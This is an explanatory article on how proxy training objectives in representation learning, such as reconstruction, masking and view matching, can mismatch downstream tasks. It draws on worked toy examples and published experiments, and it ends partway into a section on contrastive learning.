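# Proxy objectives in representation learning and their mismatch with downstream tasks

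## What a proxy objective is and why it can miss the tasks that follow

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as images or text, into lists of numbers, called representations, that make later problems easier to solve. Developers usually train one network on a large amount of data and then reuse it for many tasks, some of which nobody had thought of when training began. Training still needs a definite quantity to optimise, so developers choose a stand-in, called a proxy objective or proxy loss, such as reconstructing the input from its representation or predicting the next word of a text. Proxy objectives often work very well, but sometimes the proxy loss keeps improving while performance on the later tasks does not improve or gets worse. This is called objective mismatch.

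### Encoder, head and proxy

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 face photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes such as smiling. They did not use the labels in training. The large part of each network, the encoder, computes 2,048 numbers from each photograph, and these numbers are the representation. A small network on top of the encoder, the head, turns the representation into the answer for one particular task. During pretraining, the first training stage, the task was unrelated to smiling. The network received two views of the same photograph, each a copy cropped, recoloured or blurred at random, and the proxy objective favoured matching outputs for the two. A further condition prevented the network from meeting this objective by giving every photograph the same output.

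After pretraining, the head that matched views is no longer needed. Someone who wants a smile detector removes it, puts a new head on the encoder and trains that head on labelled pictures. Smile detection is then a downstream task, which is any task the representation is used for after pretraining. The set of all such tasks is the task family. Dalhousie University's course notes *Principles of Representation Learning* present the split into encoder and head as what makes reuse possible, since one can freeze the encoder (leave its weights unchanged) and train heads that need little compute. The head that needs the least is a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the representation's 2,048 numbers. If a linear model can detect smiles from a frozen representation, then information about smiling is easy to extract from it. Researchers call a linear model used for this test a linear probe.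 Fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder's own weights on the downstream task, takes more compute.

MIT's *Representation Learning*, another set of course notes, lists two properties of a good representation. It should be compact, without noise or redundancy, and it should hold enough information to reason about the original. These properties conflict when the task is uncertain, since hair colour is noise for a smile detector but is what a hair-colour classifier has to predict.

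In *Learning reliable representations when proxy objectives fail*, a thesis on image representations, Darlow (2022) says developers must rely on a proxy when they do not know the downstream task, or when they know it but find it impractical to express as an objective. The face encoder is an example of the first case. Image search with short binary codes is an example of the second. The designer wants relevant pictures to have codes closer to the query's code than irrelevant pictures do, and wants the codes to spread evenly over the available space so that they discriminate well. A training loss that captures only one of these goals produces poor search results.

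Even the ordinary loss for training a classifier can fail as a proxy. If background colour predicts the digit in a picture more easily than the digit's shape does, a network may learn to rely on the background and ignore the shape. Darlow also describes a different failure in clustering, where the usual training method did not find the best solutions available under the proxy.

### Two risks

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, set out the quantity that pretraining minimises next to the quantity that later users care about. Write *U* for the encoder, *q* for its original head, *x* for an input and *y* for the answer that the proxy requires. The pretraining risk is the average loss of encoder and original head together:

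$$R_{\text{src}}(U,q)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s\big(q(U(x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Now take a later task *h*, which assigns a correct answer *h(x)* to every input, and a set *D* of heads that the user is prepared to train. The reuse risk is the lowest average loss that any head in *D* can reach on the same encoder:

$$R_{\text{reuse}}(U;h,D)=\inf_{d\in D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t\big(d(U(x)),\,h(x)\big)\big]$$

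This definition is generous to the user, who gets the best head in *D* without having to find it from limited data.

A low pretraining risk does not bound the reuse risk. An encoder and head that do well on the proxy can be fused into a single new encoder, whose representation contains only the proxy's answer, and the new head passes that answer through. The pretraining risk does not change, but the representation loses whatever else the old encoder carried, and later tasks that depended on that information can no longer be solved from it. The task *h* does not appear in the formula for the pretraining risk, so lowering that risk can guarantee something about the reuse risk only with an added assumption that links the two.

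Theorists have proposed various assumptions of that kind. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) analyzes the case where the downstream task is linear regression, but notes that the field still lacks a precise theory of how pretraining loss, data and representation jointly determine downstream performance.

Fine-tuning reduces the problem because it can change the encoder, but it does not remove it. Zakarias and Tan (2026), in *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning*, describe fine-tuning as minimising the downstream loss while keeping the encoder's weights in some neighbourhood of their pretrained values. If the proxy has left the encoder poorly suited to the task, fine-tuning has to change it more and may overwrite features that would have helped. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in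 which the downstream loss steers further training on the proxy. This stage consistently raised accuracy across several tasks, with larger gains for larger networks, so ordinary fine-tuning had evidently fallen short of the accuracy these networks could reach. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) notes that models pretrained on a misaligned proxy may even do worse than models trained from scratch.

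### Four coloured objects

A world with four equally common objects is enough to work the argument through. The proxy task is to name the colour. Two encoders both solve it perfectly:

| Object | Colour (proxy task) | Shape (later task) | Output of the full encoder | Output of the merging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | red | square | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Red circle | red | circle | (1, 0) | 1 |
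| Blue square | blue | square | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Blue circle | blue | circle | (0, 0) | 0 |

The pretraining risk is zero for both encoders. Then someone freezes them and asks for the shape. A head on the full encoder reads the second number and makes no mistakes. A head on the merging encoder receives a 1 for the red square and a 1 for the red circle, so it must give both the same answer, and one of the two answers is wrong. The same happens with the blue pair. The best possible error rate follows from a standard formula, the Bayes error, which Meng and colleagues use in their proofs. For each value *S* of the representation, take the probability of the likeliest correct answer *Y*, subtract it from 1, and average over the values:

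$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[1-\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid S)\big]=1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

No head gets more than 50% right, which is what a coin would achieve.

The figure depends on how often each colour occurs with each shape. Suppose nine in ten red objects were squares and nine in ten blue ones were circles. A head on the merging encoder could then guess shape from colour and be right 90% of the time. A benchmark with that mixture would hide most of the loss until someone used the system on a different mixture.

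Real networks rarely merge inputs so completely. For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 pictures covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks on subsets of these to name one of the three features, then fitted linear probes to the frozen layers to test whether the other two could still be read. The probes read the irrelevant features less accurately than they had from an untrained network, but still better than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes. Ordinary training thus removes only some of the information about irrelevant features, whereas the toy example removes all of it and leaves accuracy at 50%.

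Training on a proxy can also weaken a feature that would have helped with the proxy itself. In their experiments, when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode from some layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than it was before training.

### How fine a representation must be

The toy example generalises. Meng and colleagues fix a task family *H* and treat two inputs as equivalent when every task in the family gives them the same answer:

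$$x\sim_H x' \iff h(x)=h(x')\ \text{ for every } h\in H$$

This sorts all inputs into groups. An input's group is called its task-relevant state, the coarsest state sufficient for the family of tasks. Knowing the group is enough to answer every task, and any other summary that is also enough must determine the group.

With colour as the only task, the four objects form two groups. Add shape to the family and there are four. Adding a task can split groups but can never join them, because two inputs that agree on every task of the larger family also agree on every task of the smaller one. So a larger family needs a state at least as fine as before, and often a finer one. (Not always: adding the task "is it blue?" to a family that already contains colour changes nothing.)

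Suppose the encoder gives two inputs the same representation, but some task in the family requires different answers for them. A head that receives only the representation must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one. A bigger head or more labels will not help. The user has to go back to the input, by fine-tuning the encoder or training another. This argument holds for every network and every loss, but it does not settle the hard empirical question of which distinctions a given proxy will merge.

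Katende (2026), in *What Must Survive?*, reaches a related result for linear tasks, measured in the number of dimensions the compressed state needs. If the data must be compressed before the task is known, as in general-purpose pretraining, the compressed state needs enough dimensions for all the possible tasks at once. A coarse hint about the coming task can reduce that number. For the coloured objects, with one number for colour and one for shape, a compressor without a hint must keep both numbers, while a compressor given the hint "colour" or "shape" can keep only the relevant one.

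An encoder that keeps every distinction can still have a high reuse risk, because the risk also depends on the set *D* of permitted heads. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is either a red square or a blue circle, no linear head on the full encoder can classify more than three of the four objects correctly, since the two positive cases sit at opposite corners of a square. An encoder that outputs only the answer to this question loses both colour and shape, but a linear head on it makes no errors. Meng and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that recovering more of the state need not lower the reuse risk when heads are simple. A poor score on a linear probe can therefore mean either that the information is missing or that it is present in a form a linear model cannot use.

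They also tested how much a head's accuracy can fall when the representation has lost no information. They took a frozen representation and applied reversible scrambles to its coordinates. With the original coordinates, new heads reached an accuracy of 0.4096. One scramble shared by all samples made no difference (0.4099), since a head can learn any fixed convention. When samples used one of two conventions and the head had no indication of which, accuracy fell to 0.3449. It was 0.2679 with four conventions, 0.1836 with eight, and 0.0154 when the convention varied from sample to sample. Undoing the scrambles brought accuracy back to 0.4096 in every condition. The experiment shows that a representation can contain information that a new head fails to use, but it is not evidence that ordinary pretraining produces anything like these scrambles, because the researchers imposed them after training.

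### Equal on the source task, unequal afterwards

The same team compared pairs of trained encoders that performed about equally well on their source task, the task used in pretraining. One encoder in each pair learned only the source task, which concerned relations between images. The other had an additional objective that kept a chosen state recoverable from the representation. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the encoders in nine such pairs differed on the source task by an average of 0.0036. The researchers then froze the encoders and replaced the original heads with new ones trained on few labels. With the new heads, the encoders with the additional objective outperformed the others by 0.1718, nearly fifty times the difference on the source task. Source performance would therefore have given little basis for choosing between the two.

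The additional objective does not always help, however. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, all 15 networks compared had perfect source accuracy. Yet across 1,004 new tasks, the encoders with the additional objective did slightly worse when labels were few (0.6040 against 0.6410), and the difference had the same direction in all five training runs. Those tasks did not require the state that the objective protected, so the result is what the theory would suggest. It is also a good reason to distrust any ranking of encoders that does not name the tasks.

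In another experiment, Meng and colleagues tested what happens when the developer does anticipate the family of later tasks. They chose a state with three values (match, mismatch, unknown) and trained encoders to preserve it. The later tasks all combined the states of two inputs by some rule, such as whether at least one was a match or whether the two were the same. With 1 to 16 labelled examples per state, the encoders that preserved the state outperformed those that had learned only the source task by 0.1715 (95% confidence interval 0.0986 to 0.2591). With all the labels available, the gain was 0.0241 (−0.0260 to 0.0992), and five training runs per condition are too few to tell whether it is real. The difference between the two regimes makes sense, because a head with plenty of labels can learn to extract a distinction that the encoder represents awkwardly, which is hard to do from four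 examples.

Control runs make it unlikely that just any extra training signal would have worked as well. Encoders trained on random or shuffled states instead of the true ones were 0.58 and 0.66 less accurate with few labels, respectively. They were also far less accurate than encoders trained without an additional objective.

A further experiment on CIFAR-100 varied how finely the additional objective distinguished classes. The dataset groups its classes into broad categories of five, and the objective distinguished none, some or all of the classes in each category, across five levels. Mean accuracy on later tasks rose with each level, from 0.2670 to 0.3213 for one type of network and from 0.2811 to 0.3261 for another. The gain was modest for both, and source performance stayed within a preset range.

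All of this requires the developer to know the task family at least roughly, but Darlow's definition starts from the case where nobody does. The remaining option is an objective designed to work tolerably well for unknown tasks.

### Three routes to mismatch

In practice, a proxy can fail to match a later task for three reasons that recur across methods. The argument from the two risks does not identify these reasons, and more than one can apply to the same method.

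**The proxy has many equally good solutions.** Some of these representations can be useful for downstream tasks and others useless, and since their loss is the same, other factors determine which one training finds. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies contrastive learning, which makes the representations of two views of one input more similar than those of different inputs. In its experiments on images and text, models with different architectures and training algorithms reached the same contrastive loss with the same kinds of views but performed very differently on downstream tasks. The paper also proves that guarantees based only on the loss and the views can be vacuous, meaning they promise nothing better than guessing.

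*The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives a simple example. Each input has two features, each either −1 or 1, and the label is the first feature. One representation is optimal for the contrastive loss but allows no non-trivial error bound for linear heads. Contrastive learning still often works in practice, partly because of the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in preference for some solutions over others.

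**The proxy rewards discarding information.** Matching views is again the plainest instance. If the two views of a face differ in colour because the training procedure recoloured them, then any output that depends on colour makes the match worse. Luthra and colleagues derive what remains for an idealised version of the objective. A representation with *r* dimensions keeps the *r* features that are most stable from one view to the other, and a yes-or-no task survives to the extent that those features can express its answers:

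$$B_r=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\beta_j^2$$

Here β<sub>j</sub> is the overlap between the task and the *j*-th most stable feature, and *B<sub>r</sub>* ranges from 0 (the task is not recoverable) to 1 (it is fully recoverable). A face encoder might, for example, keep information about smiles but lose information about hair colour. On CelebA, *B<sub>r</sub>* was close to 1 for the most recoverable attributes at moderate values of *r*, while the average over all 40 attributes was much lower. The derivation assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited data, but its predictions matched measurements on several trained encoders.

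Losing some information would be dangerous. AIhub's *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose representation leaves out the state of the stoplights, and reports that some widely used objectives discard information that may be necessary for control.

**The proxy leads the network to learn useful features late, or to lose them over time.** Theoretical work by Saxe and colleagues, which Hermann and Lampinen discuss, found that linear networks first learn the input features that account for most of the variation in the data. A network may therefore be slow to learn a feature that matters greatly to a later task but accounts for little variation, and a short training run may end before the network learns it.

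The opposite also happens. Stuhr and Brauer (2020), in *Don't miss the mismatch*, pretrained an autoencoder, a network that learns to redraw its input from the representation, and trained a fresh linear classifier on the representations from successive stages of the run. From about the fortieth pass through the data, the classifier's loss went up while the autoencoder's own loss was still converging. They measure such damage at stage *i* by how far the classifier's loss *m<sub>i</sub>* lies above its lowest value so far, as a percentage of the whole improvement over an untrained encoder:

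$$\text{mismatch}_i=100\times\frac{m_i-\min_{j\le i}m_j}{m_1-m_{\text{best}}}$$

In this formula, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the classifier's loss on the untrained encoder and *m*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest loss of the whole run. Zero means pretraining has not yet hurt the task, and a value above 100 means the untrained encoder would have worked better. Across many combinations of proxy and task, the mismatch reduced performance by 0.1% to 5% on ordinary image sets, and by 25% to 59% in extreme cases on computer-drawn shapes.

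Early stopping, the obvious response, assumes there is a single downstream task to monitor. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) documents runs in which the training loss converges and image classification keeps improving, while segmentation declines in the later stages. Segmentation is called a dense task because it requires a label for every part of an image. Stopping these runs earlier would have improved segmentation but made classification less accurate.

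## Autoencoders: good pictures, weak features

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a representation that usually holds far fewer numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that representation. Training needs no labels, and anyone can check the reconstructions by looking at them. But even when the reconstructions look convincing, the representation can be poor for recognising what the images contain, because of how the loss counts errors.

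### What squared error rewards

The usual loss for an autoencoder is the squared error. Write *x* for the list of pixel values, *f* for the encoder and *g* for the decoder:

$$L(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x-g(f(x))\big\|^2$$

The loss adds up errors over all pixels, whatever they depict. A sky that comes out slightly too dark can therefore add more to the loss, through small errors at thousands of pixels, than a missing whisker adds through large errors at a handful. If the representation is too small to keep everything, the encoder lowers the loss most by keeping whatever makes the pixels vary most. This holds exactly for a linear encoder and decoder, where the best representation with *K* numbers keeps the *K* directions of greatest variance in the data, as in principal component analysis.

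Suppose images differ in only two independent ways. One is overall brightness, with variance 9. The other is an edge that has strength +1 in pictures of cats and −1 in pictures of dogs, so its variance is 1 if the two animals are equally common. The representation is a single number.

| What the number records | Squared error left over | Variance explained | Best accuracy, cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|
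| Brightness | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Edge | 9 | 10% | 100% |

A linear autoencoder limited to one number gives the result in the first row. Its representation explains 90% of the variance but is useless for telling cats from dogs. With two numbers, it would keep both features, and the conflict between reconstruction and classification would disappear. A nonlinear encoder could in principle pack both features into a single number, but nothing in the loss makes them easy for a later head to recover.

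If the later task were to estimate brightness, the same one-number representation would be ideal. The mismatch is therefore between the loss and certain tasks, and it depends on how much the irrelevant parts of the data vary. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) states that autoencoders ignore features that have less impact on reconstruction. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) uses a theoretical model to derive a rule of thumb for choosing between reconstruction and joint embedding, which matches the representations of different views of the same input. Reconstruction is better when the irrelevant components have low variance and little is known about which alterations of an image leave its meaning intact. Joint embedding is better when those components have high variance, as is common in real data.

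### Classifying photographs from their least important directions

The argument in this form goes back to Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They tested it on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that serves as the standard test of image classification. They computed the directions of pixel variance, threw away part of them in every image, and trained an ordinary classifier on what remained. With the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, the classifier reached 45% test accuracy. With the bottom directions, which account for only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100.)

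Some of the bottom set's lead may come from its size. Variance in natural images falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so the bottom set contains far more directions than the top set. The autoencoder is still at a disadvantage, because a small representation has to take its directions from the top. The top directions do carry information about the classes, since 45% is far above chance, but less than their share of the variance would suggest.

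To measure the fit between reconstruction and a given classification task, Balestriero and LeCun work out how much of the label structure a linear autoencoder of a given size retains. Let the columns of *Y* hold the labels of the training images, and let *P* hold the data's principal directions, ordered from the most variance to the least:

$$\text{alignment}(k)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}Y\,P_{1:k}\|_F^2}{\|Y^{\top}Y\,P\|_F^2}$$

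The measure is 0 if the top *k* directions contain no information about the labels and 1 if they contain all the label information a linear head could use. In the cats and dogs example, it is 0 at *k* = 1 and 1 at *k* = 2.

On real datasets, the alignment between reconstruction and classification depended heavily on the images. For images without a background, the two were closely aligned even when the representation was only 20% of the size of the input. Alignment was worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but ten classes instead of a hundred. On TinyImageNet, alignment rose only in proportion to the size of the representation, so full alignment required a representation as large as the image. Cluttered backgrounds plausibly use up the top directions, since a lawn fills more of a photograph than the dog standing on it.

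These calculations are for linear networks, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that they also hold for a powerful nonlinear encoder if the decoder is linear, and for any decoder at the very start of training. For the rest of training, they rely on experiments in which they trained several kinds of deep autoencoder and tracked the reconstruction error separately for each direction. The networks learned the top directions first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. In the toy example, a simple linear network with room for both features would learn each at a speed roughly proportional to its variance, so the edge would take about nine times as long as brightness. Pictures can therefore look finished before the network has learned the features that matter for classification. This would explain why the masked autoencoder, a popular variant that redraws hidden parts of an image, was still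 improving on ImageNet after 1,600 epochs (passes through the training data).

Even a fully trained autoencoder may lack features useful for classification, because their absence barely changes the reconstruction loss. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders with identical settings on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. Both could reach the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but at a given error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error is therefore no guide for choosing between two such encoders. The better representation did not reduce picture quality, provided the encoder had enough capacity, but training on reconstruction alone did not favor it.

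### Why masking can help and Gaussian noise does not

A long-standing remedy is the denoising autoencoder, which is trained to restore the original image from a damaged copy. The hope is that repairing an image, unlike copying it, requires some understanding of it. Whether it does depends on the kind of damage.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel. In a linear network, a direction with variance *v* then reduces the reconstruction error by

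$$\frac{v^2}{v+s}$$

where *s* is the variance of the noise. Take *s* = 1. Brightness is now worth 81/10 = 8.1 and the edge 1/2 = 0.5, so a one-number representation still keeps brightness. More noise changes the figures but never the order, because the expression always grows with *v*. Balestriero and LeCun prove the general version, in which additive Gaussian noise leaves the performance of a linear autoencoder's representation unchanged on every supervised task.

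Masking hides patches of the image instead. Its effect on a direction depends on which pixels vary together, so it can change which directions are most useful for reconstruction. The autoencoder can use the visible patches to reconstruct a pattern that spans several patches, but not a detail confined to a hidden one. In the linear calculations, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, where it had been poor. On the ArabicDigits images, where reconstruction already suited the task, masking worsened it unless the mask hid single pixels. The best patch size also differed between datasets. On ImageNet, masking raises an autoencoder's accuracy from about 50% to about 74%.

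A developer who does not know the later tasks can use the same mathematics to check in advance whether a type of noise will affect them at all, and so can rule out Gaussian noise. But whether a given mask will help or hurt depends on the task, so the developer cannot determine that in advance.

### What happens when pretraining goes on

In the run that Stuhr and Brauer tracked on CIFAR-10, the linear classifiers got worse from about epoch 40, while the autoencoder was still improving. If useful features were learned last, longer training should have helped. The classifiers converged properly, and those trained on later stages tended to converge faster, so poor classifier training does not explain why they got worse.

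An example makes their mismatch measure, in full the soft objective function mismatch, easier to read. Suppose the classifier's loss is 2.0 on the untrained encoder, bottoms out at 1.2 and stands at 1.4 when pretraining ends:

$$100\times\frac{1.4-1.2}{2.0-1.2}=25\%$$

By the end, the model has lost a quarter of what pretraining had gained for this task. The measure is "soft" because it uses only the downstream curve. A "hard" version subtracts the proxy's score from the downstream score. This makes sense only if both are on the same scale, as two classification accuracies are, so it doesn't work for a reconstruction error and a classification error.

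A large mismatch does not always mean a large loss of accuracy. When the task was to name the colour of the wall in 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the autoencoder's mismatch averaged 32% over training, yet its final accuracy was only 0.02 percentage points below its peak. Across the CIFAR-10 settings that Stuhr and Brauer report, stopping when the autoencoder converged instead of at the best moment lowered accuracy by at most one point. For autoencoders, the danger of training too long therefore seems real but small. The extreme losses they found on 3dshapes came from a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, which lost between 25 and 60 points on the colours of floor, wall and object. Colour does not help in judging rotation, so the network had discarded it.

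The average mismatch depended on the size of the representation, but did not rise or fall steadily with it. On CIFAR-10 it was zero for a representation of 16 numbers, 11.14% for one of 1,024, and 0.25% for one of 4,096. The variance argument can explain the low mismatch at 4,096, because a representation that size has more numbers than a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, so it has room for both class features and picture detail. The argument does not explain the result at 16. Stuhr and Brauer suggest that such a small representation may force the network to generalise, or that the network may have learned the proxy badly.

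They also tried a more flexible probe, a classifier with two layers. With 1,024 numbers, it lost 0.03 points of accuracy by the end of pretraining, while a linear classifier lost 0.75. Most of the information about the classes had evidently survived, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use as well.

### Listening for broken machines

Factories that monitor machines by sound have plenty of recordings of normal operation and very few of faults. Developers therefore train on normal sounds alone, often with an autoencoder, assuming that the sounds of a faulty machine will be harder to reconstruct. In *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, Shin and Lee (2026) used nine types of machine to test whether the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error is also the best detector.

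They trained nine autoencoders of different sizes and scored each in three ways. Two scores came from linear probes trained on labelled examples, one tested under familiar recording conditions and the other under new ones. The third came from ranking sounds by their distance from the distribution of normal sounds, and needed no labels for fitting. Each score is the probability that a faulty recording ranks above a normal one, so guessing would score 50%.

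Under familiar conditions, the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error detected best, at 76.91%, but the runner-up reached 76.77% even though four other models had lower reconstruction error. Under new conditions, the models with the lowest and highest reconstruction error scored almost the same, at 61.70% and 61.78%, and a model with mid-range error did best, at 63.85%. The rank correlation between reconstruction quality and detection was 0.40 under familiar conditions, −0.10 under new ones and 0.78 for the distance score. None of the three was statistically significant after Shin and Lee corrected for the 21 correlations they had tested. With only nine models and one correlation as high as 0.78, these results do not rule out a relationship, but they suggest that reconstruction error does not rank detectors reliably.

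The detectors in this comparison used the pattern of reconstruction errors, as is common in the field, rather than the encoder's representation. Shin and Lee also tested the representation itself, using five encoders of increasing size from one family. The smallest had the lowest reconstruction error, 3.29, and the worst results with both linear probes (65.11% and 54.78%). The largest had by far the highest error, 5.46, and the best results with both (69.38% and 59.14%). Larger encoders may produce better features for reasons unrelated to the loss, so this does not prove that good reconstruction does harm. But a developer who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the worst of the five encoders for those probes.

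Encoders trained to identify individual machines detected faults better than encoders from the same family trained on reconstruction, with best scores of 75.15% and 67.36% on the two probes. However, their identification accuracy was a poor guide to which of them would detect faults best. A proxy can therefore be useful for training models but a bad criterion for choosing among them.

### Pixel prediction against its rivals on equal terms

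Most of the evidence so far concerns identifying what is in an image or recording. Results could differ for tasks that depend on geometry, since position and distance affect many pixels. Published encoders are hard to compare on these tasks because they differ in training data, size and length of training as well as in their objective. Englert and Dubbelman (2026) removed most of these differences in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*. They trained the same encoder with different objectives, using frames from the same videos and 80,000 updates each time, and then froze it.

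The table gives four of their objectives. DINOv2 mainly matches views. I-JEPA hides parts of an image, as a masked autoencoder does, but predicts features of those parts rather than their pixels. A second, slowly changing encoder computes these features. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Objective | ImageNet classes | Camera rotation | Point tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match views (DINOv2) | 62.2 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
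| Predict hidden features (I-JEPA) | 48.3 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| Predict hidden pixels (masked autoencoder) | 42.7 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
| Remove Gaussian noise (diffusion) | 25.0 | 84.7 | 67.9 |

The masked autoencoder is almost 20 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet but 41 points ahead on estimating how the camera rotated between frames. The two middle rows give the clearest comparison, because both methods hide part of the image and differ mainly in what the network has to predict. Predicting features instead of pixels gained 5.6 points on classification and lost 47.2 on rotation. Pixel prediction is not better on every geometric task, though. DINOv2 was ahead on both datasets for estimating depth from a single image.

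The last row fits the theory of Gaussian noise, but only loosely, because diffusion training differs from a simple denoising autoencoder in several ways, including its use of many noise levels. It also usually runs for hundreds of thousands or millions of updates. The short schedule probably hurt the masked autoencoder too, since such models keep improving over long training runs. Englert and Dubbelman therefore restrict their claims to this training budget.

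Training one encoder on both objectives, by adding the masked autoencoder's loss to DINOv2's, raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.2% to 62.8% and slightly improved segmentation on all three datasets tested. So an encoder can learn to predict pixels without losing the features needed for recognition when another loss preserves them.

### The reply from larger models

The strongest case for pixel supervision comes from a model trained at a much larger scale. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Pixio, a masked autoencoder from Meta and the University of Hong Kong trained on two billion web images. The paper compares a 631-million-parameter Pixio with an 841-million-parameter DINOv3, Meta's leading view-matching encoder and the successor to DINOv2.

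With both encoders frozen, Pixio was clearly better than DINOv3 at estimating depth. Its error on indoor scenes was 0.268 against DINOv3's 0.320, and with a simple linear head the gap widened to 0.366 against 0.559. The original masked autoencoder's errors were 0.465 and 0.595, respectively. Pixio also gave better estimates of camera position in a system that reconstructs 3D scenes from two photographs, and it led by 3.1 points on a set of robot-control tasks. Segmentation results were close. On ADE20K, a standard set of everyday scenes, DINOv3 scored 50.3 and Pixio 50.2 with a linear head, while Pixio led by 1.3 points with a larger head.

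Pixio still has the autoencoder's weakness in ImageNet classification, where it trails DINOv3 under a linear probe. The gap narrows considerably when the last block of each encoder is fine-tuned, which suggests that much of the class information is present but not in a linear form. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to Pixio's objective, because the two models were also trained on different data. ImageNet pictures made up about 10% of DINOv3's training data, while Pixio's developers did not deliberately include any. In their own tests, a Pixio model trained on ImageNet classified 77.2% of the ImageNet test images correctly by looking up the most similar training images, compared with 59.5% for one trained on the web collection. The web-trained model was better at depth estimation, with an error of 0.321 against 0.395.

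Pixio's success is consistent with the variance argument, because it depended on making copying harder. If a mask hides one small patch, the network can fill the hole from the neighbouring patches without recognising anything. Hiding two-by-two blocks of patches instead, while masking the same share of the image, raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 54.3%, again measured by looking up similar images. Eight-by-eight blocks gave poor results because the missing content became unpredictable. In between, the best size depended on the task, with smaller blocks tending to suit depth estimation and larger ones segmentation. A deeper decoder also helped, apparently because the encoder no longer had to use its last layers to draw fine detail.

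A masked autoencoder's loss normally covers only the hidden patches. Yang and colleagues also tried extending it to the visible patches, so that the network had to copy what it could see, and performance dropped substantially across the downstream tasks. This is a very direct test of plain autoencoding within a modern system, and the result is what Balestriero and LeCun would have predicted.

Video is another way to make prediction hard. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads four frames in sequence, then reconstructs a frame up to 48 frames later while seeing only 5% of it. The loss is plain squared error on pixels. The network has to capture how things move to predict where they will be.

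In one demonstration by Zoran and colleagues, a square filled with random dots moves across a background of random dots. Each frame is pure noise, so an encoder that processes one frame at a time cannot detect the square. When they clustered their model's features, the moving square stood out.

On ordinary videos, the large video model's frozen features scored 77.3 for tracking points, against 36.6 for a DINOv2 encoder of similar size. For recognising what people do with objects in their hands, they scored 66.7% against DINOv2's 52.2%. DINOv2 processes frames separately, so part of this advantage comes from seeing motion rather than from predicting pixels. The video model was also somewhat better at estimating depth, where motion matters less. DINOv2 did better on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions that can often be recognised from a single frame, scoring 63.5% against 57.3%.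 The comparison does not include DINOv3.

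## Contrastive learning: which features survive when two views must match

DINOv2, which beat the pixel-trained encoders at recognising photographs, learns mainly by matching views of the same image. This training doesn't require an encoder to describe every detail, so the lawn behind a dog no longer uses capacity merely because it covers many pixels. Which features the encoder keeps depends on which ones the two views share, and which of those are needed to match them. Much of what researchers know about this comes from work on contrastive learning.

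### Pairs and the InfoNCE loss

Take a batch of photographs and make two random views of each. Two views of the same photograph are a positive pair, and views of different photographs are negative pairs. The encoder turns each view into a vector of length one, so the inner product of two vectors measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. (In practice a few extra layers, discarded after training, sit between the encoder and the loss.)

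The usual loss, InfoNCE, turns training into a multiple-choice test. Given a view *x*, the network has to pick out its partner *x*<sup>+</sup> from a line-up that also contains *m* views of other photographs:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

Here *s*<sub>+</sub> is the similarity between *x* and its partner, computed as the inner product of the encoder's output vectors *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*<sup>+</sup>). The similarities to the negatives are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>m</sub>, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. The loss falls if the partner's similarity rises or the negatives' similarities fall.

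The temperature τ controls how much more the difficult negatives matter than the easy ones. At τ = 0.5, training pushes away a negative with similarity 0.5 to the anchor about 2.2 times as hard as one with similarity 0.1. At τ = 0.1, it pushes about 55 times as hard.

### What mutual information leaves out

One explanation of why this works comes from information theory. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much knowing one of them tells you about the other:

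$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

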